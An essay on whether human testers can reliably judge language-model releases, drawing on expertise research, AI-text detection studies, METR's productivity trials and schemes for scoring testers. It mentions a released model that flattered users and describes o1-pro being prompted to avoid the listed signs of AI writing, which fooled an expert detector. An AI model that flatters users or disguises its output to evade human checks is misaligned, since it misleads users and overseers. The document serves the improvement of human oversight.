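The value of a flag also depends on how common serious faults are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of releases have a serious fault, and that a tester flags 60% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases, the tester flags 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 30 of the 220 flagged releases are faulty, so a flag raises the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 14%.

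That figure is low, even though the tester catches most faults, because sound releases are much more common than faulty ones. It may still be high enough to justify further tests, which usually cost far less than a bad release. If the tester doesn't flag the release, the probability falls to about 2.6%.

Several testers can give much stronger evidence than one. In this example, a flag is three times as likely for a faulty release as for a sound one, so each independent flag triples the odds of a fault. If three testers independently flag a release, the odds rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of about 59%.

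This depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of a fault after one flag | After three independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 20% | 14% | 59% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% |

Three testers flagging the same release means very little if testers flag half of all sound releases, but it is nearly conclusive if they flag only one in 20. No company seems to have published this rate for its own testers, so it is unclear which row describes them.

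Testers who influence one another provide less evidence. If two of the three always repeat what the first says, their flags add nothing and the probability stays at 14%. If they repeat it for half of all releases and judge independently for the rest, three flags raise the probability to only about 17%, because a single false alarm will often produce all three.

The company must also count the testers who saw nothing wrong. If ten testers judge independently and only three flag the release, the probability of a fault falls to about 1%, lower than before anyone tested it. At these rates, about two of the ten would flag a sound release and six would flag a faulty one, so three flags is much closer to the result expected from a sound release. OpenAI's statement that "some" testers had doubts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many had none.

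A company could measure both rates by recording every tester's verdict before each release and later noting whether a serious fault appeared. This would be slow. If 5% of releases are faulty, it would take about 400 releases to collect 20 faulty ones, and GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year. Planting faults would be faster. A company could deliberately make one version flatter users more, give it to testers along with unaltered versions under code names, and count how often they flagged each. The results would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and testers who knew about the exercise might look harder than usual.

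## When experience makes a tester's judgement trustworthy

Nobody outside the companies knows how often testers' warnings turn out to be right, but we can still ask whether people become skilled at testing language models through experience. Experienced people have excellent intuitions in some professions, but in others they do little better than beginners, even after decades. Psychologists can explain this difference fairly well, and it depends more on the work than on the person.

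### What skilled intuition requires

The account comes from the psychologists Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that they agreed on most of the issues.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. Such intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, even if nobody can name them. The person must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

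Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. They could do this because burning buildings show signs before they collapse, and the commanders had seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could similarly detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

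Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader can practise for 30 years without becoming skilled, because there are almost no reliable signals to learn.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Similarly, a tester who suspects that a model flatters users, and therefore keeps prompting it for praise, could produce the flattery that seems to confirm the suspicion.

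In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers explaining why some experts do well had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found skill in livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions.

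### Why confidence is poor evidence

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each one and could predict how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and a small amount of repetitive information often is. A tester who asks five similar questions about business plans and gets five gushing replies will probably feel surer than one who asks 50 varied questions and gets a mixture, even though the second tester knows far more about the model.

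Seniority and reputation don't guarantee good judgement either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance, and warn against relying only on how experts reason. A company that chooses testers because colleagues respect their judgement may be choosing them for being articulate and confident rather than for being usually right.

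### How far testers meet the conditions

Sceptics tend to underrate the case for trusting testers. A model replies in seconds, so a tester can see more examples in a month than most doctors see patients. Unlike a firefighter, who can't rerun a fire, a tester can also ask the same question again. Models also have stable habits. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of five temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks words) a model had used only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that a model's style largely survives changes in temperature.

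Related models also share some writing habits. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) tested a program trained to tell one model's writing from human writing. The program did better on a related model's writing about unfamiliar subjects than on an unrelated model's writing about familiar ones. A tester who has learned how one Claude model writes probably already knows something about how the next one will write.

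But a cue can stop working when a new version of a model is released. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models to write essays on ten everyday topics and counted the dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 1.43, below the average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays. The study is small, with one author and ten essays per model, but the drop is large and appeared again in a second set of essays. A tester who had learned to recognise OpenAI's models by their dashes would have needed a different cue for GPT-5.4.

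The same could happen with cues that matter more. Suppose a tester has learned that a model is usually guessing when it writes "I believe". If training makes the next version sound more assured, the phrase may disappear while the guessing continues, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

Of the two conditions, testers meet the one for feedback less well. They learn at once whether a program runs, but it takes weeks or months to learn whether a release was sound. Serious faults are also rare. If there were five releases a year and 5% had serious faults, a tester would have about one bad release to learn from every four years. Kahneman and Klein give a similar reason for doubting loan officers' intuitions about who will default, which is that few borrowers do.

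Any feedback testers get on their judgements tends to be incomplete. If a tester's warning persuades the company to change a model, nobody finds out how users would have reacted to the original. If the company ignores the warning and users complain, the complaints may be about something else. Testers who didn't write down their predictions can also remember them as more accurate than they were.

### Noticing something odd and judging how much it matters

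Testers' expertise is therefore likely to be fractionated as well. The table compares four judgements that a tester might make in one afternoon.

| Judgement | Are there stable cues? | When the tester learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| This program doesn't work | Yes | Within minutes, by running it |
| This reply is unlike the current version's | Mostly | Within minutes, by asking the current version several times |
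| The model often does this with users | Few in the tester's own conversations | When somebody counts |
| This will harm users | Some, depending on the harm | Months later, or never |

Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case is unusual as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, can tell that a patient fits no familiar category, and so look for a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. Testers who have talked to earlier versions of a model for hundreds of hours have had the practice needed to notice unusual replies, because they learn what is normal from every ordinary one.

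The testers who said that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off had, like the nurses, noticed something before they could explain it. But their remark is a single case, whereas blood tests confirmed the nurses' judgements about many babies.

Being able to recognise a strange reply gives a tester little help in judging how common it is, because the reply looks just as strange whether the model produces it once in 20 conversations or once in 20,000. Judging harm requires knowing who will receive the reply and what they will do, and a tester who is an authority on the model may know very little about, for example, bereaved people.

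A company can use the method that worked with the nurses by having a colleague go through particular conversations with the tester and ask what seemed different, what the old version would have written, and which sentence first caused concern. The tester may then replace "it feels off" with "it agrees before it has dealt with the question", which somebody else can count. Counting also applies the cue more consistently than a person would. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, simple formulas that imitated 29 clinicians' diagnoses were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because the formulas didn't vary from case to case.

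### Experienced users who recognise AI writing

The best direct evidence that people can become skilled at reading models' output comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, half by humans and half by a model. For each article, the freelancers decided whether a human or an AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasons.

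Of the first five freelancers, four rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was right almost every time. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well. On the first batch, these five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles in the full set.

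The experts cited vocabulary most often, in 53.1% of their explanations. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the non-experts suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came next, at 35.9%, and included "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things. Experts also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Only one expert noticed that the models often reused certain names, although 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

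These results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. The researchers never told the experts which answers were right, but people who write with a model every day know which text it wrote, so they see thousands of labelled examples. Confidence was a poor guide to who had the skill. The non-experts, who were guessing, had an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5, while the experts, who were nearly always right, averaged 4.39.

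An expert's skill can also fail suddenly. One expert caught between 86.7% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 5 of 30 in the fourth, which came from o1-pro, a new reasoning model. For the fifth, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs that experts had listed, and the expert caught none. The expert's explanations show that they were misled by o1-pro's frequent contractions and slang, which they took as signs of a human writer. The other four experts relied on different cues and still did well, so the majority vote hardly suffered, but a company with one trusted tester has no such protection.

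Writing the cues down did not fully capture the skill. The researchers turned the experts' advice into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which at best caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. The share it caught fell to 3.3% for articles written to avoid the listed signs. Formulas did beat the clinicians, but the clinicians had weak cues, and consistency matters most when cues are weak. The experts here had strong cues and could find new ones when the old ones disappeared. However, Pangram, a commercial detector trained on large amounts of text, matched the experts' vote at catching AI articles.

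Five experts are a small sample, and telling AI from human writing is easier than most of what testers do. Two versions of one model write much more alike than a model and a journalist do. There is also a definite answer to whether AI wrote a text, while judging whether a reply is too flattering is partly a matter of taste.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of feedback. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and told a randomly chosen group the right answer after each pair. People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest, and only they improved as they went on. They were also more accurate when they were highly confident, whereas people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and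 did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale.

How often people used AI did not significantly predict their accuracy in either group. This conflicts less with Russell and colleagues than it seems to, since some of their non-experts also used language models, but not for writing. The Czech passages were also much shorter than a news article. The result still suggests that a company shouldn't count hours spent with a model as evidence of skill without asking what the person was doing and whether they ever found out when they were wrong.

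### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experienced people can also misjudge a tool they use for work they know very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

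Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown is less certain than the developers' mistake about it. METR's 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method designed for small samples and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes no effect. Both intervals are far from the developers' estimate of 20% less time.

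The measured times came from the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so their records of individual tasks contradicted their overall impression. They could hardly have noticed this while working, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

The trial tested developers' judgements of their own productivity, not of a model's behaviour, so it can't show that testers are wrong about flattery or tone. It is most relevant to the productivity estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys. It also gives some reason to distrust any report that a new version is "much quicker to work with" unless somebody has timed the work.

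By 2026, AI may have been making developers faster, as those in the first trial had believed. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the gain, and still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

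Developers probably are faster now, as they believe, but they also felt faster in early 2025, when they were probably slower. Since they felt faster both times, the feeling alone doesn't show whether a developer is actually working faster.

### Building a tester's record

A company could judge its testers' skill from a record of their predictions instead of guessing. Before each release, testers would write down what they expect measurements to show and how likely they think it is. For example, a tester might write "the new version will apologise unnecessarily more often than the old one, 80%", and somebody else would then count unnecessary apologies in both versions. Counting them in the version the tester saw is better than waiting for users' complaints, because the company may change the model before release.

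The Brier score, a standard way to score such predictions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Testers' predictions of serious faults alone would reveal very little about their skill. If 5% of releases have a serious fault, someone who predicts a 5% chance every time, without ever opening the model, gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. A tester who flags 60% of faulty releases and 20% of sound ones, and who gives the correct probability of a fault for both flagged and unflagged releases, would average 0.0454. It would take about 1,500 releases to tell the two apart with 80% power.

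Ordinary predictions accumulate much faster. A tester who made ten predictions for each of five releases a year would have 50 after one year. It takes 47 to distinguish a tester who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing, if the predictions are independent and could easily go either way. Predictions about one release usually overlap, so it would more realistically take two or three years. By then the company could also check whether the things a tester called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. If they did, that tester's confidence would be useful evidence.

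Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise in which team members imagine that their plan has failed badly and take two minutes to write down why. Testers could imagine that the company withdrew the model a week after release. Their reasons would give the company specific things to measure, and the exercise could help them voice the warnings they find hardest to raise, because they would not have to oppose the launch to express a doubt.

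Secretly altering some versions of a model would show sooner how reliable a tester is. Suppose a tester tries 40 versions over several months, and the company has made 20 of them more flattering. If the tester flags 12 of the altered versions and 4 of the unaltered ones, the hit rate is 60% (95% interval 39% to 78%) and the false-alarm rate is 20% (8% to 42%). This tester would be three times as likely to flag an altered version as an unaltered one, though the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 1.2 to nearly 8. Pooling several testers' results would give a more precise figure for the team, but not for each member.

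The company should compare these rates with those from simple counting. Suppose the alteration raises flattery from 5% to 20% of conversations. A person who reads 20 conversations with each version and flags any version that flatters in three or more would catch 79% of the altered versions and wrongly flag 8% of the others. The tester in the example does worse. But the person counting knew what to look for, and finding that out is most of a tester's job. The company should therefore vary the planted changes and record separately whether testers noticed a difference, named it correctly and estimated its frequency.

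Two published projects have scored related kinds of prediction. OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour using a simulation rather than testers' impressions. In METR's first trial, developers wrote down how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew which they would get. Without those written forecasts, people could easily have misremembered being sceptical from the start.

Planted changes could also train testers, if the company reveals the answer after each session. The research on nurses led to a course that teaches new nurses the early signs of infection, and the Czech readers improved after fewer than 20 answers. But the easiest way for a company to add flattery is through hidden instructions, which may produce a cruder fault than training does, so testers could become very good at spotting mainly the cruder kind. Versions the company has already withdrawn for real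 faults would be better practice, at least for testers who haven't used them before.
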